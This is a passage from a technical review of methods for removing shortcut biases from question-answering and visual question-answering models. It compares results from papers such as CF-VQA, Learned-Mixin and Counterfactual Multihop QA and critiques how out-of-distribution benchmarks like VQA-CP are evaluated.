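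4. Freeze that model and train two more classifiers for the coarser division.
5. At test time, average the weights of all seven classifiers.

BAI reaches 72.7% on HANS, with a spread of 0.9 over five runs, and 82.3% on MNLI. It raises accuracy from 33.5% to 65.0% on PAWS, the test set of question pairs that share most of their words, but lowers it from 91.0% to 84.2% on the ordinary test of duplicate questions. The researchers chose the checkpoint using the out-of-distribution data, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. They cite CVC but leave it out of their comparison, where CVC-MV's 71.5% on HANS would have come second.

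BAI's accuracy depends heavily on how the examples are grouped. With random groups in place of the automatic ones, it scores 62.4% on HANS, the same as ordinary BERT. In a version with a single round of training, groups based on word overlap give 65.6%, and the automatic groups give 69.9%. If overlap is the confounder, grouping by it should have worked best. The researchers allow for several confounders at once, and their two-group division seems to separate easy examples from hard ones. If so, BAI may work partly by giving hard examples more influence, much as reweighting does.

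Still, the change of graph led to a change of procedure in BAI, unlike in CVC-IV. The graph was only part of the reason, because BAI also builds on invariant risk minimisation, an existing method for learning predictors that work equally well in different groups of data. The paper also criticises methods with a shortcut model for needing either prior knowledge of the bias or a heuristic design, which applies to CVC too.

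The two approaches can also be combined. *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Tian et al., 2022) uses causal intervention during training and removes the direct effect of the bias at test time. It reports better results than earlier debiasing methods on natural language inference and fact verification, with no loss of in-distribution performance.

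## Which distribution shifts debiased models withstand

CF-VQA's gains are on VQA-CP v2, and CVC's are mostly on questions with misleading options or sentences. The two kinds of test break the training pattern in different ways, and a high score means something different on each.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose "no" is the correct answer to 80% of the training questions of one yes/no type. Suppose a model that uses only the picture gets 70% right, however common each answer is. The table shows how three simple strategies perform as "no" becomes less common.

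| How often "no" is right in the test | Always answer "no" (%) | Go by the picture (%) | Always answer "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| 60%, shortcut weakened | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 50%, shortcut useless | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 20%, frequencies reversed | 20 | 70 | 80 |

Only the picture strategy has the same accuracy in every row. When a test reverses the frequencies, as VQA-CP does, the best of the three strategies is to reject the usual answer, which doesn't require the picture. A model can therefore score high on such a test either by ignoring the shortcut or by avoiding the answer it suggests. Distinguishing the two requires a second test in which the training pattern still holds.

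If the shortcut has only become weaker, removing it completely isn't always best. Always answering "no" is still more accurate than going by the picture as long as "no" is correct more than 70% of the time. Ideally, a model would rely on the shortcut according to its new reliability, but that can't be determined from the training data. Ignoring the shortcut is a reasonable compromise, while avoiding the answer it suggests helps only if the pattern has reversed.

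A distractor, such as the sentence added to passages in Adversarial SQuAD, leaves the original evidence in place but can mislead a model that uses the shortcut. A model without the shortcut should give the same answer with or without the distractor. A model that avoided the sentence sharing the most words with the question would do well on the altered examples but badly on the original ones, where that sentence usually contains the answer.

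### Where CF-VQA's gain lies

CF-VQA gains 16.6 points on VQA-CP v2 with the S-MRL network and SUM fusion. Niu and colleagues also report accuracy by answer type, from which we can calculate each type's weight in the overall accuracy and how many points it contributes.

| Correct answer | Share of test questions | S-MRL (%) | CF-VQA (%) | Points added overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 29% | 42.85 | 90.61 | 13.9 |
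| A number | 15% | 12.81 | 21.50 | 1.3 |
| Anything else | 56% | 43.20 | 45.61 | 1.3 |

Yes/no questions make up less than a third of the test but account for 84% of the gain. With the UpDn network, they account for practically all of it. Accuracy on yes/no questions rises from 42.27% to 91.15%, while accuracy on the "other" questions, those in the last row, falls from 46.05% to 44.97%. (It rises by about three points if we compare it with the lower score that Niu and colleagues got when they trained UpDn themselves.)

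This is the pattern to expect from a method that avoids the usual training answer, since doing so settles only yes/no questions.

### The criticism of VQA-CP

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, object to three common practices:

1. Most methods exploit the way the test was built. For each question type, answers that are common in training are rare in the test and vice versa, so it pays to invert the training frequencies. Some methods, including Learned-Mixin, even use the question-type labels that determined the split.
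2. VQA-CP has no validation set, so researchers choose settings and decide when to stop training by looking at test accuracy.
3. To check performance on ordinary data, researchers retrain the method on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that inverts frequencies finds little to invert there, and the check misses the problem.

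To show how much the first practice can raise scores, they wrote a program that ignores the picture and reads only the question's opening words. It picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare for that question type in training. On VQA-CP v2 it gets 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, both higher than any published method in their comparison. It gets 0.02% on the rest. CF-VQA scores seven points higher on yes/no questions, which may come from using the picture or from avoiding the usual answer more consistently than random guessing does.

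One method trains a network on ordinary examples plus copies in which the picture is replaced with a random one, and penalises it for giving the correct answer to the copies. With a strong penalty, the network reaches 55.37% on VQA-CP v2, slightly above CF-VQA. But on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, which follow the training pattern, its accuracy is 54.24%, compared with 64.73% for the same network without the penalty.

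Clark and colleagues had no validation data with a shift similar to the test set's, so they tuned Learned-Mixin's entropy penalty on the test set, which they call an important caveat. The strengths they chose vary by a factor of 400, from 0.005 on one synthetic dataset to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so a user with a new dataset would have little idea which strength to try first.

Knowledge of the test also helped debiasing on Adversarial SQuAD. One version of the shortcut model ignores pronouns and numbers when it matches words, because the sentences added in the test never share those with the question. Learned-Mixin with the penalty gains 9.3 F1 points on AddSent with this version, compared with 5.8 with the version that matches all words.

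The criticism applies less directly to CF-VQA. Its question branch learns from the question itself, without question-type labels, and Niu and colleagues fit the constant $c$ on training data. They also leave the training data unchanged, and object that generating extra examples defeats the purpose of VQA-CP. However, they support their use of equal null scores with accuracy on the test set. They also conclude from CF-VQA's good performance on VQA v2 that it doesn't over-correct, a check that Teney and colleagues consider inadequate.

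The appendix to the CF-VQA paper includes a better check, which measures accuracy on held-out VQA-CP training questions. A model that ignored the shortcut should do about equally well on these and on the test set, as in the picture column of the invented example. The table compares yes/no accuracy on the two sets, using figures from different papers whose held-out samples may differ slightly.

| Method | Held-out training questions (%) | VQA-CP v2 test (%) |
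|---|---|---|
| UpDn without debiasing | 79.45 | 42.98 |
| Random guess, training frequencies | 70.10 | 25.87 |
| Random guess, inverted frequencies | 55.36 | 83.25 |
| Random pictures, strong penalty | 64.22 | 83.89 |
| CF-VQA, Harmonic, UpDn | 79.09 | 74.81 |
| CF-VQA, SUM, S-MRL | 66.24 | 90.61 |

CF-VQA with Harmonic and UpDn comes close to the ideal, gaining more than 30 points on the test set and losing almost nothing on the held-out questions. Inverting the frequencies could not achieve this. The version with the best overall test score, SUM with S-MRL, scores 24 points higher on the reversed questions than on the held-out ones, where it does worse than a program that guesses without using the picture. This is strong evidence of over-correction, although the same method scores 81.13% on yes/no questions after retraining on VQA v2.

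Teney and colleagues support continued use of VQA-CP, but recommend holding out 8,000 training questions and testing the same trained model on both those and the test set. They also suggest focusing on "other" questions, where guessing is nearly useless. On these questions, CF-VQA with S-MRL and SUM gains 2.4 points over the published baseline, a more cautious estimate of its benefit than the headline figure of 16.6.

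### Rare answers in ordinary data

Three later benchmarks keep a natural training set and look for the test questions on which a shortcut fails. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built GQA-OOD from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. They group questions by both their type and the things they mention, so that the color of roses and the color of violets belong to different groups. They then keep groups in which some answers are much more common than others. With $d$ possible answers and frequencies $p_i$, the condition is

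$$-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i < 0.9$$

The left side would be 1 if all answers were equally common. Within each remaining group, an answer belongs to the "tail" if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count, and to the "head" otherwise. In an invented group with 70 red roses, 20 white, 6 blue and 4 yellow, the average is 25 and the limit is 30, so every answer except "red" is in the tail. Tail answers are less common than the group's most common answer but not necessarily strange.

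GQA-OOD also has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so researchers don't have to tune on the test set. Kervadec and colleagues used the benchmark to retest three ensemble methods on the UpDn network.

| Method | Tail (%) | Head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn without debiasing | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 |
| RUBi, keeping the question branch at test time | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 32.2 | 35.9 |
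| Bias product | 30.8 | 34.5 |

All three methods lower accuracy on rare answers, which they were meant to improve, and lower it even more on common ones. Keeping RUBi's question branch at test time, without subtracting anything, restores accuracy to the original network's level, so the question's direct effect helps accuracy more than it hurts on this test.

The poor results of Learned-Mixin and the bias product may partly reflect their shortcut model. On GQA, it uses answer frequencies from the fine-grained groups instead of broad question types. The GQA validation set has fewer than four questions per group. If the training groups are also small, their frequencies nearly determine the training answers. The shortcut model would then be overconfident, and the robust branch would learn little.

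Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, used an algorithm to find shortcuts in the VQA v2 training set. It searches for combinations of question words and detected objects in the picture that often go with one answer. They keep such a combination as a rule for predicting the answer if it applies to at least about eight training examples and is right for at least 30% of them. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the training examples it covers, but it fails when the question asks what sport people are playing on the field in the background and the answer is soccer.

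The search produced about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. The VQA-CE evaluation uses these rules to divide the VQA v2 validation set into three groups. For 63,298 questions, called counterexamples, every rule that applies gives a wrong answer. For 147,681 easy questions, at least one rule gives the right answer. No rule applies to the remaining 3,375. VQA-CE can test any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining it.

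UpDn scores 33.91% on the counterexamples and 76.69% on the easy questions. The table shows how several methods change these scores. The last column gives the share of counterexamples a test would need for the method to beat UpDn overall. Counterexamples make up 30% of the actual data.

| Method | Change on counterexamples | Change on easy questions | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
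| RUBi | −1.66 | −1.66 | never |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | +0.35 | −3.57 | 91% |
| The same with CSS | +0.45 | −14.61 | 97% |
| Random pictures | +0.50 | −0.48 | 49% |
| LfF | +0.36 | −0.09 | 20% |

CSS adds training examples in which it masks important words or objects. Learning from Failure (LfF) uses a deliberately biased classifier to debias another, and was not designed for VQA-CP. LfF is the only method here without a net loss, though all the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The methods other than LfF gain 4 to 19 points on VQA-CP v2.

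A low score on counterexamples doesn't by itself prove shortcut use, because questions on which every simple rule fails will include ambiguous and unusual ones that would be harder for any model. But that difficulty can't explain why the debiasing methods gain so little over UpDn on the same questions. A more likely reason is that a question-only branch can't represent a rule that also requires an object in the picture, such as a racket. In the CF-VQA graph, such a rule acts through the joint knowledge K, so it is part of the effect that the subtraction is meant to keep.

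Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, constructed a benchmark called VQA-VS with a separate test set for each of nine shortcuts. Four of these use only language, such as the question type or a keyword. Two use only objects in the picture, and three combine words with objects. To find the keyword $w$ that goes best with the correct answer $a$, they compute

$$\mathrm{MI}(w,a) = \log \frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}$$

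where $f$ counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and $K$ is the total number of examples. The ratio compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. "Grass" and "green" would score highly. The researchers then group the questions by keyword, or by one of the other features, and select rare answers with the same thresholds as GQA-OOD.

The choice of keyword depends on the correct answer, which a model doesn't know when it reads the question, so the groups may not match the associations the model uses. The benchmark's testing rules are sound, because researchers choose settings on validation data that follow the training pattern and evaluate the same trained model on an ordinary test set and all nine shifted ones. Si and colleagues find that Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty improves UpDn on only a few of the nine shifted sets. More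 generally, methods designed for one shortcut did not improve results on all the test sets.

Neither Kervadec and colleagues nor Dancette and colleagues tested CF-VQA, so their results are evidence against RUBi, the most similar method, more than against subtraction itself. Pre-training helped more than any debiasing method in the VQA-CE comparison. ViLBERT, which learned from captioned pictures before it was trained on VQA, scores 39.24% on the counterexamples, 5.3 points above UpDn. These results date from 2020 to 2022 and come from networks much weaker than current multimodal models, so they are useful for comparing those methods but can't show how much a question-only branch would help a model today.

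### The cost on ordinary data

Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty does well on VQA-CP v2, but after retraining on VQA v2 it gets only 56.35% there, compared with 63.48% for UpDn without debiasing. Most of the loss is on yes/no questions, where accuracy falls from 81.18% to 65.06%. The program that guesses according to training frequencies, without the picture, gets 65.55% on the same questions. (Guessing scores well above 50%, probably because annotators often disagree and the scoring then gives credit for both answers.)

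The penalty accounts for nearly all of the drop in the ordinary test score. Adding it to Learned-Mixin lowers that score by 6.9 points and raises the shifted test score by 3.2.

Removing a shortcut unavoidably lowers accuracy on data that follow the training pattern, because the shortcut helps there. In Clark and colleagues' Indicator data, an added token usually names the correct label. On data with the same pattern, ordinary training gives 86.49% accuracy, while training with random tokens gives 78.94%. Removing this shortcut should therefore lower accuracy on such data by about 7.5 points.

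The bias product is 5.2 points less accurate when the token is random than when it is informative, so it has removed most of the shortcut but not all of it. Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty scores 77.65% and 76.77% in the two conditions, so it hardly uses the token, and on random tokens it is about two points below the ideal. Ensemble debiasing therefore works well when a shortcut becomes useless, provided the shortcut model captures it exactly.

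The loss of accuracy on the ordinary test can also be very small. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about locations from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting texts, and then tested on location questions. Their shortcut model used only the type of each name in the text, such as person or place. The bias product raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.23% to 44.42% on location questions and from 59.27% to 60.02% on the ordinary test. Learned-Mixin with the penalty reached 47.77% on location questions but fell to 57.74% on the ordinary test.

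### Learning from a factual and a counterfactual teacher

Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, try to avoid this drawback by training a second model, the student, on the output of a debiased one. The student is an ordinary network without extra branches. Its two teachers are predictions from the same trained model, which has a shortcut branch, as in CF-VQA or Learned-Mixin. The factual teacher is the full prediction, including the shortcut. The counterfactual teacher is the debiased prediction, which is the TIE for CF-VQA and the NIE for Learned-Mixin and RUBi.

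For each training example, let $L_f$ be the cross-entropy loss of the factual teacher and $L_c$ the loss of the counterfactual teacher. The student learns to match a blend of the correct label and the counterfactual prediction:

$$w = \frac{L_f}{L_f + L_c}, \qquad P^{\text{target}} = w\,P^{\text{label}} + (1 - w)\,P^{c}$$

The factual teacher affects only the weight $w$. Niu and Zhang use the true label instead of the teacher's prediction because the label is more accurate.

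Suppose the counterfactual teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If the shortcut favours that answer, the factual teacher might give it 0.9. The factual and counterfactual losses are then 0.11 and 0.69, $w$ is 0.13, and the student's target for the correct answer is 0.57. If the shortcut favours another answer, the factual teacher might give the correct one only 0.2, so $w$ is 0.70 and the target is 0.85. The target is therefore higher on questions where the shortcut fails, which has an effect similar to reweighting, but the student still learns from the other questions.

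A harder variant uses only the label when the factual teacher's loss is at least as high as the counterfactual teacher's, and only the counterfactual prediction otherwise. Niu and Zhang prefer this variant for weaker counterfactual teachers such as RUBi.

| Teacher | VQA-CP v2 test, teacher → student (%) | VQA v2, teacher → student (%) | Held-out VQA-CP questions, teacher → student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
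| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 52.01 → 51.31 | 56.35 → 62.05 | 58.38 → 63.68 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty and CSS | 58.95 → 60.17 | 56.98 → 62.57 | 53.89 → 58.63 |
| CF-VQA, SUM, S-MRL | 55.05 → 55.17 | 60.94 → 63.40 | 57.86 → 59.96 |

Niu and Zhang report that with Learned-Mixin as the teacher, the student recovers most of the lost accuracy on ordinary data and scores less than a point lower on the shifted test. With CF-VQA as the teacher, the student scores slightly higher on VQA v2 than S-MRL without debiasing, which gets 63.12%.

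The held-out results for CF-VQA don't support that description. On yes/no questions, the student scores 66.81% on the held-out set and 90.79% on the test set, so it over-corrects about as much as its teacher. The method can help, since with Learned-Mixin as the teacher, yes/no accuracy on the held-out set rises from 67.17% to 77.33%. But the student follows the counterfactual teacher most closely where the shortcut works, so it can also learn to avoid the usual answer. Niu and Zhang name dependence on the counterfactual teacher as their main limitation.

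The weights also account for only part of the improvement. A student that learns only from the counterfactual CF-VQA teacher reaches 62.62% on VQA v2, about two thirds of the way from the teacher's 60.94% to 63.40%. For Learned-Mixin, learning only from the counterfactual teacher gives about half the gain.

The method's results were more convincing on SQuAD. Niu and Zhang trained BERT on the questions whose answers all lie in the first sentence of the passage, using a Learned-Mixin teacher with a branch for this position bias. They then tested the model separately on questions answered in the first sentence and questions answered elsewhere.

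| Model | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without debiasing | 86.41 | 16.17 |
| Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 |
| Student | 87.04 | 79.97 |

Most of the improvement comes from Learned-Mixin, which gains more than 63 points on the shifted questions and loses little on the others. A model that merely avoided the first sentence could not do well on both sets. When a shortcut holds for every training example, as it does here, debiasing can leave the robust branch with nothing to learn. In this case the branch still has to learn which words in the first sentence are the answer, because the shortcut only identifies the sentence.

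The student's own contribution is to remove the small drop in score on questions answered in the first sentence. It also removes a small drop when the models are trained on all of SQuAD, with no artificial position bias. In that setting, BERT scores 88.65, Learned-Mixin 88.44 and the student 88.79.

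## Questions with several shortcuts at once

When a model tends to answer "no" or to look for the answer in the first sentence, researchers can identify the shortcut and build one branch for it. Other questions allow several shortcuts, each through a different part of the input. Multi-hop questions, the main hard case, require two or more facts from different places, and a model can skip any one of them.

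### Answering without combining the facts

HotpotQA is a widely used dataset of multi-hop questions. In its "distractor" setting, a model receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. It must answer the question and identify the supporting paragraphs and sentences. One question asks until when the 2008 presidential candidate who employed Devorah Adler served in the U.S. Senate. One paragraph says that Adler was Director of Research for Barack Obama's campaign, and another says that Obama served in the Senate from 2005 to 2008. But a model can also answer correctly without learning whom Adler worked for, by looking for any period of time that fits "until when" and finding "from 2005 to 2008".

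Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use the term "disconnected reasoning" for reaching the right output without combining the facts. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses Trivedi and colleagues' test for it, DiRe, which replaces each question with two copies, each containing only one of the two supporting paragraphs. A model that produces the right output from these copies can't have combined the facts. BERT's F1 for answers is 74.2 on the ordinary questions and 47.5 on the DiRe test. Guo and colleagues treat the difference of 26.7 points as the part of the score due to true multi-hop reasoning.

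That interpretation is too strict. If only one paragraph mentions a period in the Senate, a person could also guess the answer from it, so a high DiRe score partly reflects the questions themselves. A model that can answer from one paragraph may still combine both paragraphs when it has them. The DiRe score is therefore better understood as an upper limit on disconnected reasoning than as a measure of how often it happens.

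### Counterfactual Multihop QA

Guo and colleagues take each paragraph in turn as S and group the remaining paragraphs as C. Their causal graph has three intermediate variables. K₁ is what the model extracts from the question and S, K₂ is what it extracts from the question and C, and K combines K₁ and K₂. All three point to the output Y, which covers both the answer and whether S is a supporting paragraph.

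The researchers treat K₁ → Y and K₂ → Y as shortcuts. Along the first path, the model answers from the Obama paragraph alone. Along the second, it concludes by elimination that S must be the one that supports the answer, because none of the other paragraphs mentions a period of time.

The second path is not always a shortcut. If S is a distractor, C contains both supporting paragraphs, so a model can reason from C. With ten paragraphs, this is true for eight of the ten choices of S. Guo and colleagues first narrow the paragraphs down to the most relevant ones, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

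To estimate the two shortcuts, they mute one part of the context at a time:

- **C** is swapped for paragraphs that belong to other questions in the same training batch.
- **S** stays in place, but they select 15% of its tokens, replace most of these with random tokens or a mask symbol, and leave a tenth of them unchanged.

Muting S leaves about 86% of the paragraph intact. In most cases a reader could still find the relevant fact in it, so the score for this "shortcut" can partly reflect reasoning over both paragraphs.

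Unlike CVC and CF-VQA, the method has no separate shortcut branch. One network $F$ computes all the scores, and training applies the usual cross-entropy loss to their sum:

$$F(q, s, c^*) + F(q, s^*, c) + F(q, s, c) - C_0$$

Here $C_0$ is a learned constant that stands for the output with K muted. The researchers use this sum to predict the start and end of the answer, its type, and the supporting paragraphs and sentences. At test time, they use only $F(q, s, c) - C_0$.

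Guo and colleagues describe this as the total indirect effect (TIE), which is computed by subtracting a term that leaves the shortcuts active while muting the mediator. That term should depend on the question and the paragraphs, but $C_0$ is the same for every example. The subtraction therefore can't remove a shortcut that favours a particular answer in a particular example. They acknowledge that the learned constant is only an approximation.

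They also tried a version of $C_0$ with the same value for every candidate, which can't change which candidate is chosen because only differences between scores matter. This version gets an answer F1 of 73.8 on the ordinary questions and 45.9 on the DiRe test, almost the same as the full method's 74.0 and 45.5, so any benefit for answers must come from the training.

An invented example shows how the training could help. Suppose the correct answer needs 2 points from a shortcut, which is evidence in S alone, and 2 points from evidence that requires S and C together. If the muting were complete, the shortcut would count in both $F(q,s,c^*)$ and $F(q,s,c)$, so each term would need to supply only 1 of its 2 points. The joint evidence would count only in $F(q,s,c)$, so that term would need to supply both of its points. At test time, the network uses $F(q,s,c)$ alone, so the shortcut would contribute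 1 point and the joint evidence 2.

Training this way only halves the shortcut's influence. With the light muting of S, the result is weaker still. The shortcut now counts in all three scores and the joint evidence in two, so at test time they contribute about 0.67 and 1 point respectively. This calculation assumes that the network uses each piece of evidence equally wherever it appears.

### Results on HotpotQA

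Guo and colleagues applied the method to four models. XLNet is a language model similar to BERT, while DFGN and HGN add a network that passes information along links between parts of the text. The table gives F1 before and after applying the method. A lower DiRe score means less disconnected reasoning.

| Model | Answers, ordinary | Answers, DiRe | Supporting sentences, ordinary | Supporting sentences, DiRe |
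|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 83.8 → 82.8 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 86.6 → 86.6 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 83.8 → 85.4 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 81.4 → 83.5 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, except for HGN's answers. Its benefit for answers is also small and inconsistent. The gap between the ordinary and DiRe scores grows by 3.5 points for HGN and 1.8 for BERT, barely changes for XLNet, and shrinks by 2.2 for DFGN. The method helps more with identifying supporting sentences, especially with BERT, where the gap grows from 19.7 to 28.2. The paper's headline gain of 5.8 points is the difference between that 28.2 and the 22.4 of an unmodified HGN, a different model.

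The effect is larger on the stricter exact-match score. For supporting paragraphs, BERT's DiRe score falls from 17.3 to 3.7, while its ordinary score rises from 86.1 to 87.9. To get credit on the DiRe score, the model has to identify both paragraphs correctly, each from a copy that lacks the other. The method clearly makes this rarer, but a model that had only become more cautious about incomplete evidence would show the same change.

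On a second dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, BERT's DiRe score for answers starts at only 11.6, so there is less disconnected reasoning to remove. The method lowers it to 9.8. Ordinary answer F1 falls by 0.8 points for BERT, 2.6 for HGN and 6.0 for DFGN. These drops are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of performance as comparable.

Guo and colleagues trained BERT with only one of the two shortcut terms. On HotpotQA answers, the DiRe score rose from 47.5 to 50.2 with the term for K₁ and to 48.8 with the term for K₂, and fell only with both. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model with one shortcut blocked uses the other. For supporting sentences, however, each term alone lowered the score, by 2.2 and 6.4 points, and the two together lowered it by 9.5. The explanation may be right for answers, but differences this small are weak evidence without repeated runs. The experiments also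 include no ensemble debiasing method, so they don't show whether the causal graph helped.

### Two branches for one question

A single input can also carry more than one shortcut. *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the question's direct effect in VQA into shortcut bias and distribution bias. Shortcut bias comes from the question's content. For example, a model may learn to answer "right" whenever "hand" and "holding" appear together. Distribution bias comes from the question type, as when most training questions of one type have the answer "yes".

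Their method, DCCE, extends CF-VQA with a second branch. The content branch is a network that takes the whole question and produces the score $z_q$. The type branch looks up how often each answer occurs in training for that question type. It smooths these frequencies slightly, takes their logarithm, and multiplies the result by a weight to give $z_t$. As in Learned-Mixin, the network learns this weight for each example.

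During training, Song and colleagues combine the main network's score $z_k$ with one branch at a time, using $\log\sigma(z_q + z_k)$ and $\log\sigma(z_t + z_k)$. They add Learned-Mixin's entropy penalty for the type branch, but reduce it to zero over the first two thirds of training to avoid over-correction. Only at test time do they add all three scores and subtract the effect of both branches:

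$$\mathrm{TIE} = \log\sigma(z_q + z_t + z_k) - \log\sigma(z_q + z_t + c)$$

The table shows accuracy with the UpDn network when they subtract one branch, both or neither.

| Branches subtracted | VQA-CP v2, all (%) | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) | VQA v2, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| Content | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
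| Type | 58.93 | 89.02 | 51.05 | 45.32 | 49.96 |
| Both | 59.12 | 91.12 | 45.74 | 46.11 | 61.01 |

On VQA-CP v2, the content branch alone adds 13.8 points and the type branch alone adds 19.2. Using both adds 19.4, so the content branch contributes almost nothing once the type branch is present. If the two corrected different mistakes, the total gain should be about 33 points. The content branch contributes much more on the ordinary split, VQA v2, where the type branch alone reduces yes/no accuracy from 81.18% to 51.52%. With both branches, accuracy is 77.99%.

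The improvement on number questions is not good evidence that the model counts, although Song and colleagues give an example in which they say it counts the plates. The program by Teney and colleagues that inverts the training frequencies scores 49.30% on these questions without using the picture, and DCCE's type branch uses the same kind of frequencies. On "other" questions, where guessing from such frequencies is nearly useless, DCCE gains only 0.06 points over UpDn.

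Song and colleagues also counted the questions that each branch corrects. Among the corrected questions, the share that both branches correct is about 70% for yes/no questions, 35% for "other" questions and 6% for number questions. They conclude that neither branch is enough on its own. But the content branch corrects more than 11,000 "other" questions while accuracy on that type falls by about a point, so it must also turn at least as many right answers into wrong ones. The two branches may correct different questions only because they change different answers.

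### Penalties instead of subtraction

Questions about videos with sound add audio as an input, so a model can also take shortcuts that rely on two inputs together. In *COCA*, Lao, Pu and colleagues (2023) consider shortcuts from the question alone, the question with the video, and the question with the audio. For example, a model may answer "left" when the question is about the "first sound" and the scene contains a piano, regardless of the audio.

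Lao and colleagues don't build shortcut branches or subtract anything at test time. They train the main network not to have an opinion when the evidence is missing. To target the question-only shortcut, they keep the question but replace the video and audio with an unrelated pair, and penalise the network if its prediction differs from equal probabilities for all answers. With $N$ possible answers and prediction $P$, the penalty is

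$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log N - H(P)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The penalty is zero for a uniform guess and grows as the network becomes more confident.

For the question-and-video shortcut, the network uses the original question to select relevant frames, but elsewhere it receives a version with half the words swapped with those of another question. The question-and-audio shortcut is handled the same way. A second set of losses is meant to prevent over-correction by requiring the prediction to stay the same after harmless changes, such as adding extra frames or appending "in the video" to the question.

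The target of equal probabilities is too strict because it also penalises legitimately narrowing the possible answers. Even without the video, "how many" should make a number more likely than "piano".

When an example has several shortcuts, Lao and colleagues weight the three penalties by their relative size. If the penalties are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so training concentrates on the shortcut that the network is using most. A shortcut with a smaller penalty weight gets a larger weight on its harmless-change loss. The question-only shortcut has an average penalty weight of about 0.5 in the training data.

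On MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of more than 40,000 questions about videos of musical performances, the base network answers 69.61% of questions correctly. Correcting the question, video and audio shortcuts separately adds 1.25, 0.51 and 0.76 points. Correcting all three with equal weights adds 1.42 points, little more than correcting the question shortcut alone. The example-specific weights raise the gain to 2.03 points, still less than the 2.52 points that the separate gains add up to. These results come from the dataset's ordinary test set, so they show that the penalties help training but not that the model would stay accurate if the shortcuts changed.

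### The limits of adding branches

The number of possible shortcuts grows quickly with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n - 2$ ways to keep some and leave out others. That gives 6 for three inputs, but a HotpotQA question with ten paragraphs has 1,024 possible selections of paragraphs, of which 768 lack at least one of the two supporting ones. Even this count is too low, because several shortcuts can use the same input. For example, one can use a question's content and another its type.

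Researchers don't need a branch for every selection of inputs. A branch that receives more inputs can also learn the shortcuts that need only some of them, so with $n$ inputs, $n$ branches that each leave out a different one could represent every shortcut that ignores at least one input. But any two of these branches share all but two of the $n$ inputs, so they will tend to learn the same things. Branches with more inputs can also make more valid inferences, which the method would then remove.

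Overlap is harmful when a method multiplies the branches' probabilities. Suppose again that a calibrated shortcut branch gives option A 0.8 and the other two options 0.1 each. If a second branch has learned the same shortcut, the two together give A 0.97. To bring the product back to 0.8, a robust branch with no other evidence has to give A about 6% instead of one third, so it learns to avoid an option it should treat like the others.

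Subtraction at test time can go wrong in the same way. Suppose, using DCCE's formula, that the main network gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of 0.25, with a null score of 0, and the content branch gives "no" 1 and "yes" −1. With this branch alone, the TIE is 0.26 for "no" and 0.18 for "yes", so the answer is "no". If the type branch repeats the content branch's scores, the TIE becomes 0.11 for "no" and 0.22 for "yes", and the answer changes to "yes" even though the type branch adds no new information.

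Song and colleagues name the overlap of their two biases as a limitation, but expect it to matter little. Their training can't prevent the overlap, because the two branches are never combined in the same training prediction and so are never trained to divide the shortcut between them. A plausible remedy would be to train all the shortcut branches together to predict the answer, so that two identical branches would share the evidence, and only then use them to train the main network.

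Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in CVC by adding one term for each branch. Two identical branches double every option's score and leave the ranking unchanged. CVC can still suffer from a branch that learns nothing, such as the one with the question and options on MCTest, which has only 2,640 questions. Adding it lowered accuracy on the altered questions with every version of the loss:

| Shortcut branches and loss | Ordinary questions (%) | Altered questions, average (%) |
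|---|---|---|
| Passage and options only | 69.4 | 56.0 |
| Both, one softmax over the summed products | 70.1 | 52.4 |
| Both, separate losses, no weights | 70.2 | 52.7 |
| Both, separate losses, weighted | 70.8 | 54.4 |

Dilution probably contributes to the drop, along with the difficulty of training the new branch. A branch that can only guess gives every option about the same probability, so its part of the loss amounts to ordinary training and does nothing to remove the shortcut. But dilution can't fully explain the drop, because the weighted version does best of the three even though it gives more weight to the branch with the higher loss, which should be the one that can only guess.

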